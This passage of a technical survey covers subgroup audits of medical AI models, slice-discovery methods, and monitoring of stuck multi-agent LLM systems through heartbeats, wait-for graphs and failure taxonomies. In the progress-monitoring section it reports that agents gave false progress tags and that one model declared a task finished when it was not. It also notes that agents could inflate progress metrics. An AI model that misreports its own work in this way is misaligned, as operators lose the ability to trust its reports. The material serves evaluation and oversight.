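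Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suspect that the labels are the main cause. Software had extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' reports, and nobody had checked whether it worked equally well for every group. Doctors also underdiagnose some of the same groups, so a model could learn the same pattern from their diagnoses. The researchers could not test this directly because they had no independent record of who was ill. A critique, *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022), argues that biases in the datasets make the finding hard to interpret.

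Differences in disease rates between groups can also contribute. Suppose 200 of 1,000 young patients and 600 of 1,000 old patients are ill, and a model gives these results.

| | Young patients | Old patients |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients labelled healthy | 50 of 200 (25%) | 90 of 600 (15%) |
| Healthy patients labelled ill | 50 of 800 (6%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |
| Patients labelled healthy who are ill | 50 of 800 (6%) | 90 of 390 (23%) |

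The model misses a larger share of ill patients among the young than among the old, but its "healthy" results are more reliable for the young. The study found the same reversal. An accurate model gives lower risk scores to a group in which disease is rare, so a single cut-off misses a larger share of that group's ill members. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reply that the missed patients go without treatment either way, and that hospitals should still aim for equal underdiagnosis rates. But when disease is more common in one group than another, no imperfect model can equalise all three rows of the table.

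These comparisons depended on information about the patients. All three collections recorded age and sex, but only the Boston one could be linked to data on race and insurance, and about 100,000 of its X-rays lacked those details.

### End-of-life conversations

A hospital can also audit a model before relying on it. Stanford's hospital wanted to identify patients who might die within a year, so that staff could talk with them about the care they wanted. In *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022) tested two models, Stanford's own and one from Epic, which makes medical records software.

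The auditors asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within a year, or within two years for patients in primary care. They did this because waiting a year to see who died would have taken too long. If a doctor said "no," the model was supposed to flag the patient.

In the cancer wards, doctors answered "no" in 105 of 150 cases, and the Epic model flagged 28 of those 105, a sensitivity of 27%. Among Hispanic patients whose recorded race was "Other", it flagged two of 22, both women, and none of the 13 men. Splitting patients by sex alone, rather than by ethnicity and sex together, would not have shown the result for these men.

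Several of the doctors cared most about how often they would agree with a flag, but this measure did not reveal the subgroup failure. They agreed with 88% of flags overall and with both of the flags the model raised in the Hispanic subgroup. A model that rarely flags anyone in a subgroup can have a perfect score on this measure while missing nearly everyone who needs attention.

The audit did not identify a cause. The model may have underestimated the men's risk, or the doctors may have overestimated it. Lu and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because doctors answered "no" about as often for this subgroup as for patients overall. The model's scores for these men were also unusually low. Doctors expected nine times as many deaths among them as the scores implied, compared with three times as many for all patients.

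Thirteen cases are little evidence, and some patients appeared more than once because they returned to hospital. The audit estimated uncertainty by resampling, which gave a range of 0% to 0% for the men's sensitivity because all 13 cases were failures. A standard exact method gives a range of 0% to about 25%, the top of which is just below the overall 27%. Doctors thought the model should flag only three men in this subgroup on the general wards and one in primary care. The audit also compared many subgroups, so some would have looked bad by chance.

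The Stanford model was already in use on the general wards, where doctors agreed with 68 of its 85 flags but with only two of seven for Hispanic patients whose recorded race was "Other". This is the opposite kind of error from the Epic model's, and the evidence is just as thin. Doctors could see the Stanford model's flags while they answered the question, and one admitted consulting them occasionally, so the audit probably made the model look better than it was.

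An audit for one part of the hospital took an average of 115 hours of work over eight to ten months. The doctors spent only about seven of those hours answering the question, and most of the rest went on obtaining, linking and analysing data. All ten staff members Lu and colleagues surveyed said that subgroup results would affect whether they used a model.

### Newer models and reporting rules

Subgroup gaps have also appeared in newer kinds of model. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a model trained on both images and text. On the Boston X-rays, its underdiagnosis rate differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Each group had more than 25,000 cases, so sampling error cannot explain a gap that large. Still, the result comes from a research dataset, and a hospital might choose a different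 cut-off or have a radiologist check the model's answers.

In a study described by MIT, most of the models had good overall results but were less accurate for some racial or sex groups. The gaps were larger in models that were better at predicting a patient's demographic group from an X-ray. This may be because the models use demographic traits as a shortcut, much as the collapsed-lung model appeared to use drains.

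In other cases, the important subgroup is defined by a feature of the image rather than by demographics. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined a model that classifies parts of mammograms. The model was more likely to miss abnormalities where the breast tissue looked pulled out of shape, even after the analysis accounted for age, race and breast density. Race had no significant link with missed abnormalities. An audit limited to demographic groups would not have revealed the model's main weakness.

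Staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, advise developers to include enough patients from relevant subgroups to analyse each one, and to test on patients not used in training, preferably at different hospitals (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*). Developers may include extra rare cases, although this can make the overall score unrepresentative. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* calls subgroup testing an important requirement for FDA approval, and notes that it is possible only if the test set records each case's subgroup.

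Under TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 update of the TRIPOD reporting guideline for prediction models, researchers should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, warn against calling a model "validated" just because it has been tested, since its accuracy can vary between places and over time. They recommend testing on each hospital in turn after training on the others, which can reveal hospitals where the model does badly.

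Lu and colleagues found that at least 15 guidelines recommended reporting items of this kind by 2022, but that developers of models in use often left these items out of their reports.

### What carries over to agents

Companies that run AI agents can repeat the mistake of predicting cost instead of need. Suppose a company judges its support agents by how quickly they close requests, and a request closes when the customer stops replying. Customers who struggle to write in English may give up sooner, so their requests close fastest. Reporting closing times by language would make these customers look the best served when they are the worst served. To find the problem, the company would need to measure need separately, for example by checking whether the fault a customer reported is still there a week later.

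Coarse success labels are common too. A coding benchmark may count a bug as fixed if the program passes its tests, regardless of what the bug was or how much help the agent had. Suppose 80% of the bug reports name the faulty file, and the agent fixes 90% of those bugs but only 40% of the others. Its overall success rate is then 80%. Like the chest drain, the file name shows that somebody has already done much of the work. The 40% rate is the relevant one for a programmer who wants help finding bugs.

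Rare, severe cases also have little effect on an agent's average. During the blackout, Waymo's cars made at least 7,000 crossings of dark traffic lights and impeded three fire department responses. Counting those three as failures among the crossings would have raised the failure rate by less than 0.05 percentage points.

The three techniques for finding hidden subgroups can be adapted to multi-agent evaluations with little change. An evaluator can label tasks by type before a test, read the traces of failed runs, or use software to group similar failures. Like patients, the people whom agents affect differ in age, language and disability, so a clinical audit is a fairly direct model for checking who gets worse service.

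### Where agents differ from patients

Medical audit methods are harder to apply to the agents themselves. Petrick and colleagues warn that several images of one patient are not independent cases, and tell developers never to split them between training and test data. The outcomes of agents that work together are also dependent, often more strongly. Twenty deadlocked runs of DPBench contain 100 hungry philosophers but only 20 independent failures, so an evaluator who counts philosophers will greatly overestimate the evidence. Training and test data should likewise be split by run, or by deployment if agents leave files behind for later runs.

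An agent's subgroup can also change, whereas a patient's age and medical history stay the same whichever doctor reads the X-ray. The copy of a model that loses every tie in DPBench's seat 5 could sit in seat 1 in the next run, and the agents in Choe's simulation received a new destination each time they reached one. Comparing results by model might therefore miss a problem that comparing them by seat or destination would reveal.

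In a multi-agent evaluation, a subgroup's score can also depend on the other agents in the test. If a hospital took fewer X-rays of patients with drains, the collapsed-lung model's AUC on the other patients would stay the same. In Anthropic's office marketplace, by contrast, the weaker agents got worse prices partly because they faced stronger ones. A report of a multi-agent subgroup score therefore needs to describe the other agents, and the score may not hold with a different mix of agents.

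In medicine, as in multi-agent systems, one individual's result can affect another's. The care programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied automatically selected only the top 3% of scores, so one patient's selection could push another below the cut-off. Recorded race can also be unreliable, and the category "Other" combines people who may have little in common.

But evaluators can run experiments on agents that doctors cannot run on patients, since nobody can change a patient's age and repeat the X-ray. An evaluator can restore the same starting conditions, swap the places of two agents and run the task again. If the failure moves with the agent over repeated runs, the likely cause is that agent's model or instructions. If it stays in the same place, the cause may be the rules, the surroundings or the neighbouring agents.

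## Searching for failing subgroups that nobody has named

An evaluator has to notice which agents, tasks or users are doing badly before swapping two agents can help explain why. Evaluators usually start with disaggregated evaluation, which reports a metric separately for each subgroup, such as a success rate for each user language. This works when somebody has recorded the right features and thinks to check them, as the auditors at Stanford's hospital did when they combined ethnicity, race and sex.

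Combinations of features soon become too numerous to list in a readable report. Ten yes-or-no features define 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, full combinations, so a test with 1,000 tasks has less than one task per combination on average. If the evaluator can also ignore some of the features, there are 3<sup>10</sup> − 1, or 59,048, possible subgroups.

### Combinations that single features hide

An evaluator who checks one feature at a time can miss a subgroup in which everyone fails. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population that is half Black and half White, with equal numbers of men and women in each half. A classifier gives a positive result, such as a loan, to every Black man and every White woman, but to no Black women or White men.

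| Share who get a loan | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Reports by race and by sex each show 50% for both groups. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. It can happen unintentionally, and they found similar, less extreme gaps after applying standard machine learning methods to real data. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), common methods for making classifiers fairer often pass checks on single features while leaving large gaps for combinations.

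### The audit as a search

Kearns and colleagues treat the audit as a search over a class of subgroups that the auditor chooses, such as all combinations of certain features. For each subgroup *g*, let *α*(*g*) be its share of all cases and *β*(*g*) the gap between its rate and the overall rate. The auditor looks for the subgroup with the largest product *α*(*g*) × *β*(*g*), and the system passes if no product exceeds a stated limit. For version B of the support agents, specialist requests made up 4% of all requests and their success rate was 83.5 points below the overall rate, so the product is 3.3 points.

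Multiplying by the subgroup's share keeps the search from returning tiny subgroups whose bad results are probably due to chance. But like the overall rate, it gives little weight to rare and serious harms, so they need a separate check.

Finding the worst subgroup is hard in general. Kearns and colleagues proved that the audit is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, in which a program must find a rule that predicts an outcome slightly better than guessing, even if no rule predicts it perfectly. They are equivalent because membership in a subgroup with unusual results helps predict those results, and a rule that predicts results describes a subgroup. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve either problem quickly for every dataset, even if the subgroups are simple combinations of yes-or-no features.

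That result concerns the worst case, and ordinary learning programs often find useful rules anyway. For example, Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to audit subgroups based on 18 features in a dataset about communities and crime. An audit also needs less data than the number of subgroups suggests, because the number of cases required to estimate all the share-weighted gaps grows with the number of features. But a failing subgroup may still exist even if the learning program finds none.

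Multicalibration applies the same idea to predicted probabilities. Predictions are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the tasks with a predicted 80% chance of success succeed. Suppose a system predicts 80% for 1,000 tasks and 800 succeed, but only 40 of the 100 Turkish tasks among them do. The predictions are calibrated overall but far too optimistic for Turkish, so a company that used them to decide which tasks need a human would assign humans to too few Turkish tasks. Multicalibration requires the predictions to be approximately calibrated within every subgroup of a large class. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed it in 2017 and gave an efficient algorithm for achieving it, but the algorithm relies on a program that can solve the same hard learning problem.

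### Searching combinations of recorded features

Automatic search for groups of cases on which a system fails unusually often is known as slice discovery. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, describe a method for data with recorded features. Its input is a table with one row per case and one column per feature, plus an error for each case, which can simply be 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The user first sorts numbers such as age into bands. The method gives each subgroup *S* a score:

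score = *a*(*e<sub>S</sub>*/*e* − 1) − (1 − *a*)(*n*/*n<sub>S</sub>* − 1)

Here *e<sub>S</sub>* is the subgroup's error rate, *e* is the overall error rate, *n<sub>S</sub>* is the number of cases in the subgroup and *n* is the total number of cases. The first part raises the score of subgroups with high error rates, and the second lowers the score of small subgroups. A subgroup can score above zero only if the weight *a* is above 0.5, because a subgroup can't contain more errors than the full set of cases. Sagadeeva and Boehm set *a* to 0.95 in most experiments.

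The search starts with single features, such as "language is Turkish". It drops any subgroup smaller than 32 cases or 1% of the total, whichever is larger, and scores the rest. It then combines the remaining subgroups into pairs, threes and so on. A combination can't have more cases, or more errors, than any of the subgroups it combines. The program uses these limits to calculate the highest score the combination could reach. If that score is too low for the list of worst subgroups, the program drops the combination and any more specific version of it without checking them against the data.

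This makes the search exact, so the subgroups it returns are the ones with the highest scores. On a census dataset of 32,561 people with 14 features, it never took more than 68 seconds on a large server. But in datasets where many features were correlated, Sagadeeva and Boehm still had to stop at combinations of three or four features. Kotsampougioukoglou and Tsoumakos, of the National Technical University of Athens, reproduced their results. The method is available as a Python library, Sliceline.

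### Clustering cases by what they contain

SliceLine can't find a subgroup if no column records the feature that defines it. For the collapsed-lung model, nobody had recorded which patients had a chest drain. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) searches the images themselves in three steps.

The first step turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images close together. Domino uses models such as OpenAI's CLIP, which place images and phrases in the same space, so a photo of a dog lies near the words "a dog". The second step sorts the images into clusters with similar embeddings, model predictions and correct labels. One cluster might contain photos of empty skies that the model wrongly labelled "bird". The third step takes each cluster's average embedding, subtracts the average for its most common class, and describes the cluster with the nearest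 of several thousand phrases.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a model and one or more known weak subgroups, using photos, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino identified 36% of the weak subgroups, while earlier methods identified no more than 23%. For photos, Domino's top-ranked phrase named the subgroup correctly in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on why the model was weak there.

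When a model relied on a spurious feature, such as the chest drains, Domino's clustering step did worse than simply grouping photos by the correct answer and the model's answer. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like theirs could give developers a false sense of security. On 886 similar test settings, the method in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) was more accurate than Domino.

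These accuracy figures mostly come from the ten cases that a method ranks as most typical of a cluster. All ten can belong to the weak subgroup even if the cluster misses most of that subgroup. *CB-SLICE* (2026) therefore adds a second measure, the share of the weak subgroup that the matching cluster contains.

### From the worst tenth to a description

Clinical records have so many features that an exhaustive search can produce more subgroups than anyone can review. In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) present AFISP, a method that instead first finds the patients for whom a model does worst and then looks for a description of them.

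Subbaswamy and colleagues used AFISP to test a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, with data on 60,998 hospital stays and 91 features such as illnesses, age and how the patient was admitted. AFISP estimated the model's expected error for each combination of features, then selected the patients with the highest expected error, trying subgroups of many sizes. The model's AUC was 0.986 overall but 0.919 for the worst 5% of patients. They chose the worst 10% for further study because it was the largest fraction with an AUC below a baseline model's 0.944.

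A second program then looked for rules of at most three features that distinguished these patients from the rest. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 13 subgroups remained. The worst was 562 patients with anaemia and an unspecified lung disease, for whom the AUC was 0.81. Nine of the 13 descriptions needed more than one feature, so a report on single features would have missed them. Two of the printed descriptions are identical but have different numbers of patients, so the published list is missing a detail. Retraining the model with more patients from the worst subgroup improved its results for that subgroup and overall.

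An exhaustive search of 34,716 combinations of up to two features flagged 748 subgroups, including all 13. Many of the 748 contained largely the same patients. In simulated data with one deliberately weak subgroup, the exhaustive search found it in about 95% of trials and AFISP in 83%. With only 50 trials, that difference could be due to chance. AFISP was much faster with thousands of features. An evaluator with 20 features could run the exhaustive search, but would then need a way to merge overlapping results.

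### Missing records and faults in the image

Hospitals often receive images without the patient's age or the type of camera. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li et al., 2026) presents CAPRA, a method that estimates such features from the image itself. The evaluator uses a small set of images with known features to correct the estimated probabilities, and can then compare error rates across the estimated groups. For retina photos, knowing the features of 2% to 5% of images provided most of the benefit.

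CAPRA's groups matched the most important recorded feature for 83% of retina photos, 82% of skin photos and 71% of chest X-rays. But they were a poor guide to the size of the gaps between subgroups. The gap for retina photos was 19.0 points with CAPRA's groups and 4.9 with the true ones, and the gap for skin photos was 10.8 with CAPRA's groups and 33.4 with the true ones. The method can therefore suggest where to look, but an evaluator needs records of the true groups to measure the harm. When the researchers trained fairer models with the estimated groups, the worst group's accuracy improved in 14 of 15 comparisons, although average performance fell in four.

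Some failures may depend on an image's sharpness or noise, which records don't include. Clustering by embedding could also miss these failures, because models learn to ignore such variation and their embeddings may leave it out. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) measure how much of each X-ray consists of fine detail and how much of broad shapes, then cluster images with similar profiles. In one test of a model that detects fluid around the lungs, splitting patients by age, sex or direction of the X-ray gave groups with AUCs between 0.82 and 0.86. The worst group found by their clustering had an AUC of 0.645.

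That group appears to be a collection of leftovers, because its score matches the score reported for all images whose profiles fitted no cluster of at least ten. It shows that the model does poorly on unusual images, but it doesn't identify a single kind of image. At a Spanish hospital, the model did better on the leftovers than on average for two of three conditions. Halimi and colleagues didn't compare their method with clustering by embedding, so their claim that such clustering would miss these failures is plausible but untested.

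### Whether the findings are true and useful

A developer who acts on a wrong description may spend months collecting the wrong data. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) therefore tested whether slice discovery helps people reach correct conclusions. They showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 photos and asked them to describe where an object-recognition model did badly. Some groups came from Domino, some from another method, PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's mistakes. The researchers then found more photos that fitted each description, and counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photos was more than 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that kind of object.

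By this standard, 73% of descriptions based on Domino's groups were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random mistakes. Only the difference between Domino and random mistakes was statistically significant.

A group that was easy to describe was no more likely to reveal a real weakness. When at least 15 of the 20 photos fitted a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, about the same as for all descriptions of groups found by the two methods. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the methods pick out the failures within a group. Twenty photos in which the model missed broccoli on pizza look like a clear pattern, even if it recognises most other broccoli on pizza. The students also often disagreed with each other. Three looked at each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot.

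In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) ran the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 on samples from two public question-answering benchmarks, where it got 44% and 51% of questions wrong. SliceLine found subgroups with error rates of up to 57% on the first benchmark and 93% on the second. The researchers then tested 48 single properties, such as question length, by looking for patterns in one half of the questions and checking them in the other, but confirmed none. In an earlier analysis of the second benchmark, one property was associated with a 36-point difference in error rate in the first half of the questions but only a five-point difference in the other half.

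This doesn't show that the errors were random. Repantis and colleagues tested single properties, whereas SliceLine's subgroups were combinations. Their samples of 150 and 115 questions were also small. In simulations with samples of that size, their method confirmed a real 15-point difference less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be about 37 points on the first benchmark and 47 on the second before the method confirmed it 80% of the time. The method did work on 160 questions they wrote themselves, where the model failed 65% of those that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the rest. It is therefore best to treat a search result as a guess to check on new cases, and an empty result from a small sample as weak evidence that no subgroup is failing.

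### What to record about agents

These methods work on agents with little change if the operator records the right features. Each feature should describe the situation before the agent starts work.

| Feature | What to record | A failure it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Role | The agent's job, such as writer or reviewer | Reviewers get stuck more often than writers |
| Queue | Where the task waited and its priority | Low-priority tasks starve |
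| Model version | The exact model and instructions | An update makes one role worse |
| Partner | The roles and versions of the agents it works with | Two versions misread each other's messages |
| Position in the dependency graph | How many tasks it must wait for, and how many wait for it | Delays build up at the end of a chain |
| User language | The language of the request | Some customers get worse service |
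| Tool | The tools available at the start | One broken tool stops every agent that needs it |

The dependency graph shows which tasks need results from which others. For robots and cars, the operator should also record the goal's location. If the operator didn't record a feature such as language, software can estimate it from the request, and people can check a small sample by hand to measure the software's errors.

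Other features exist only in the text of a request, such as whether the user mentions a deadline. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduces SemSlicer, which uses a language model to label data by any criterion an evaluator writes down. The evaluator could add these labels to the table as extra columns and run SliceLine on it.

### An invented search

Suppose a company's agents make 2,000 code changes, where one agent writes each change and another reviews it. The company is halfway through updating to a new model, so half the writers and half the reviewers use it. Of the 2,000 changes, 200 (10%) fail. The evaluator has six yes-or-no features: the writer's version, the reviewer's version, whether the request is in English, whether the writer can use a web browser, whether the task is urgent and whether other tasks are waiting for it. That makes 12 subgroups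 based on one feature and 60 based on two. The table gives some of the scores, with *a* set to 0.95.

| Subgroup | Failed changes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| New writer | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | −0.05 |
| New reviewer | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | −0.05 |
| New writer, old reviewer | 50 of 200 (25%) | 0.98 |
| Old writer, new reviewer | 50 of 200 (25%) | 0.98 |
| Request not in English, browser available | 31 of 200 (15.5%) | 0.07 |

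The two versions look equally good in either role, but changes fail four times as often when the writer and reviewer use different versions as when they match. This is a milder form of the checkerboard. A program that first picked the most informative single feature and then searched only within it could easily miss the pattern, because neither the writer's version nor the reviewer's version shows a gap on its own. SliceLine finds the pattern because it drops a subgroup only if no combination within that subgroup could score high enough.

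The evaluator then checks all three high-scoring subgroups on 2,000 new changes. The mismatched pairs fail 24% and 26% of the time, while the failure rate for non-English requests with a browser falls to 10%. A result like 31 failures in 200 would occur by chance about once in 100 subgroups, so it isn't surprising to see one among 72. The evaluator reruns all the mismatched changes with matching versions, and only 6% fail. The company can fix the problem by updating writers and reviewers in pairs, without deciding which version is better.

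### Features that only restate the failure

The search would have gone wrong if the table had included a column for whether the change hit its time limit. Suppose 120 changes hit the limit and all of them failed. That subgroup would score 7.8 and push the mismatched versions down the list, although membership in it only means that a stuck agent didn't finish. Kearns and colleagues warn about the extreme case, a subgroup made up of exactly the cases a system got wrong. Any imperfect system looks unfair to that subgroup.

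Less obvious columns, such as the number of retries, the length of the trace and the last error message, can cause the same problem because they depend partly on whether the run went well. The features in the table above can also change during a run. An agent may switch to a second tool because the first one broke, and an operator may move a stuck task to the urgent queue or give it a new partner. If the log keeps only the final values, the second tool and the urgent queue will look like causes of failure. The log should therefore keep the original values and record later changes separately.

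Clustering whole traces creates a similar problem. An evaluator could follow Domino's steps by turning each trace into an embedding, clustering the embeddings and asking a language model to describe each cluster. But failed traces often contain repeated commands, error messages and apologies, so the clusters may mainly separate failed runs from successful ones. Clustering only the requests and starting conditions is a better way to find out which tasks are likely to fail. Clusters of whole traces are more useful for sorting known failures into kinds, such as repeating a broken command or waiting for a reply that never comes.

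## Detecting stuck agents and locating the fault inside a run

A search for failing subgroups usually starts after the runs have ended, but an operator needs to know which agent is stuck while a run is still going. After the run, an engineer needs to know which agent's action caused the failure and at which step.

### Signs of life and signs of progress

The simplest monitor checks that each agent's program is still running. Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026) propose a common format for this check in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*. Each agent sends a short message, called a heartbeat, at an interval it has declared. If a server receives no heartbeat for 2.5 intervals, it marks the agent as unreachable. For an agent with a ten-second interval, this happens after 25 seconds.

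Missing heartbeats reveal a crash, but a program can keep sending heartbeats after its work has stopped. The draft protocol therefore adds an optional counter, which the agent increases whenever it completes a step. If the counter doesn't change within a stated time, the server marks the agent as stalled. However, any model call, tool call or message can count as a step, so an agent that retries a broken tool every ten seconds would keep increasing its counter and never be marked as stalled.

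*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this an infinite agentic loop, in which an agent repeats model calls, tool calls or handoffs because nothing effectively limits them. A looping agent may be the busiest one in the system, so activity is a poor sign of progress. The time since the agent last completed a subtask is a better sign, if something outside the agent confirms the completion. That confirmation could be one more passing test for a coding agent, or a parcel scanned at the customer's desk for a delivery robot. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends measures of this kind, but its examples also include lines of code changed, which an agent could increase by rewriting the same lines.

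Agents' reports of their own progress are not a reliable way to find stuck agents. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, required customer-service agents in tau2-bench to end each message with a tag for the stage they had reached, then compared the tags with the state of the simulated environment. On telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 gave an acceptable tag at least 87% of the time before acting and after finishing, but only 6% to 12% of the time in between. Most of their wrong tags named a stage they had already passed. The newer GPT-6 Astra was right every time in the middle of a task but only 48% of the time at the end, after the researchers removed some formatting that hid its tags. In another run, a model declared a task finished when the customer's connection ran at 27.5 megabits per second, although the task required at least 200. A monitor that relied on such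 reports would raise alarms about agents that were doing well and stop tracking some that had given up.

### Circles of waiting

An operator can detect many deadlocks without waiting for a time limit by keeping a wait-for graph, which has a node for each agent and an arrow from each waiting agent to the agent it is waiting for. If every resource has a single holder and no agent can proceed without what it is waiting for, a cycle of arrows means a deadlock.

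Suppose three coding agents each need to edit two files, and each has locked one of them.

| Agent | Has locked | Waits for | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Database file | Login file | A → B |
| B | Login file | Payment file | B → C |
| C | Payment file | Database file | C → A |

The arrows lead from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. The cycle formed when C asked for the database file. Before that, C could have finished and released the payment file to B. Cancelling any one agent ends the deadlock. If the operator cancels C, B gets the payment file, finishes and releases the login file to A.

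*SyncPlan* (2026), a planning method for LLM agents, runs this check whenever an agent starts to wait for another. Before adding an arrow from C to A, it looks for an existing path from A to C. Here it finds one through B, so it detects the deadlock as soon as C makes its request.

A cycle is weaker evidence of deadlock when several copies of a resource exist. Suppose A needs either of two test machines, B and D each have one, and B is waiting for A. The arrows between A and B form a cycle, but D isn't waiting for anyone, so A can take D's machine when D finishes. The agents are deadlocked only if everyone who could free a machine is also waiting, directly or indirectly, for the same group.

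The graph also depends on a record of who is waiting for whom. Software can log locks easily, but an agent that asks a colleague a question in a chat may leave no such record. Agents can also stop without waiting for each other in a circle. Hasan and BusiReddyGari found that many of the philosophers did this, waiting by default.

### Waiting and looping without a cycle

Starvation produces arrows but no cycle. If agent D needs the database file while A and B keep passing it between them, D's arrow points first to A and then to B, but no arrow leads back to D. An age limit catches this by raising an alarm when any task has waited longer than a set time. The age must be measured from when the task arrived, because if it restarts whenever the task moves to another queue, the alarm may never go off.

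The stall rule in the Agent Status Protocol would miss a starved task, because it ignores tasks that are queued, delegated or awaiting approval. That is sensible for a task waiting for a manager's signature, but a starved task can remain queued forever, so detecting it requires a separate age limit.

In a livelock, the agents are acting, so the graph may have no arrows. A repeated-state check looks for situations that have occurred before. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests computing a short fingerprint of each action and its result, then comparing it with those of the last few steps. This would soon detect two robots that keep backing away to the same squares, but not two agents that keep halving each other's number, because the numbers are different every time. The time since the last completed subtask would reveal both.

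Successful runs can also contain repetition. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) examined 310 runs in which agents diagnosed faults in computer systems. More than 90% of the successful runs with the model Kimi-K2 contained repeated steps. An agent may read the same measurement several times to see whether a service is recovering, so a monitor that cancelled every repeating agent would stop many that were about to succeed.

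Many deployed systems use simpler rules. According to *The cognitive companion* (2026), the agent framework LangGraph stops a run after 25 steps by default, while OpenHands checks for five patterns of stagnation. A step limit eventually ends a loop, but it doesn't stop an agent that is waiting for a lock, because that agent takes no steps.

### Limits that are too short or too long

If a monitor cancels and restarts any subtask that passes a time limit, a short limit will interrupt agents that are only slow, and a long one will leave stuck agents idle. Suppose a company's agents start 1,010 subtasks a day and ten get permanently stuck. Of the other 1,000, 100 take more than five minutes, ten more than 20 minutes and one more than an hour.

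| Limit | Healthy subtasks cancelled | Minutes of good work lost | Minutes lost to stuck agents | Total minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 100 | 500 | 50 | 550 |
| 20 minutes | 10 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| 60 minutes | 1 | 60 | 600 | 660 |

The 20-minute limit loses the least time here. A shorter limit could be better if stuck agents held locks that others needed, since each minute would then delay several agents. It could also be better if the monitor only warned an operator, because the operator could then dismiss a false alarm after a glance at the screen, and the agent would keep its work.

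The table leaves out what happens after a restart. If a specialist request always needs 30 minutes, a 20-minute limit will cancel it every time. Specialist requests would then have a success rate of zero because of the monitor. If such requests were rare, the overall success rate would hardly change. Gosmar and colleagues recommend setting limits for each agent and, where useful, each type of task. Past completion times for the same type of task are a reasonable starting point.

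Limits on individual agents also complement fleet-wide alarms. Waymo's new alert, for example, responds to a surge in requests about dark traffic lights, so one stalled car would not set it off.

### Fourteen ways to fail

After an alarm shows that an agent is stuck, an engineer still has to find out why. Software can cluster similar traces, but engineers need agreed names for the failures they find in them. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used list of these names, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST).

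Six experts read about 150 traces from five multi-agent systems that worked on programming and mathematics. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. The experts started without a list of failures. They described each problem they saw, compared it with earlier ones and continued until they found nothing new in further traces.

Three of them then held three rounds in which they independently labelled five different traces, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 in the final rounds (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). People who helped to write the definitions could therefore apply them consistently, but newcomers might agree less.

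Cemri and colleagues identified 14 failure modes in three categories: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking the work. They then had OpenAI's o1 model label a larger set of 1,642 traces from seven systems. Agreement between o1 and human labels had a kappa of 0.77. About one in six of the failures o1 reported was not in the human labels, and o1 missed about a quarter of the failures that humans had labeled.

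Three of the modes directly concern repetition or stopping at the wrong time.

| Failure mode | Meaning | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | The agents needlessly redo completed steps | 15.7% |
| Unaware of termination conditions | The agents don't recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| Premature termination | The agents stop before reaching the goal | 6.2% |

The percentages for all 14 modes add up to 100, so they appear to be shares of the failures found, not of the traces. These three modes account for about a third of the total. Sebin and colleagues linked both termination problems strongly to failed runs, while repetition was common in successful ones. They recommend putting stop conditions and loop detectors outside the model.

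The 14 failure modes don't include deadlock or starvation, perhaps because agents in many of the systems took turns in a conversation. Anyone evaluating agents that work in parallel would have to add both. The traces came from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the percentages may not hold for newer models.

The list still shows differences that a success rate hides. On the same programming tasks, a system called MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer design and coordination failures than another, ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many checking failures. MetaGPT was better overall, but its developers could have learned from ChatDev about checking.

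### Naming the agent and the step

Failure attribution means identifying which agent and which step caused a run to fail. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest step where correcting a single action would have turned failure into success. The responsible agent is the one that acted at that step.

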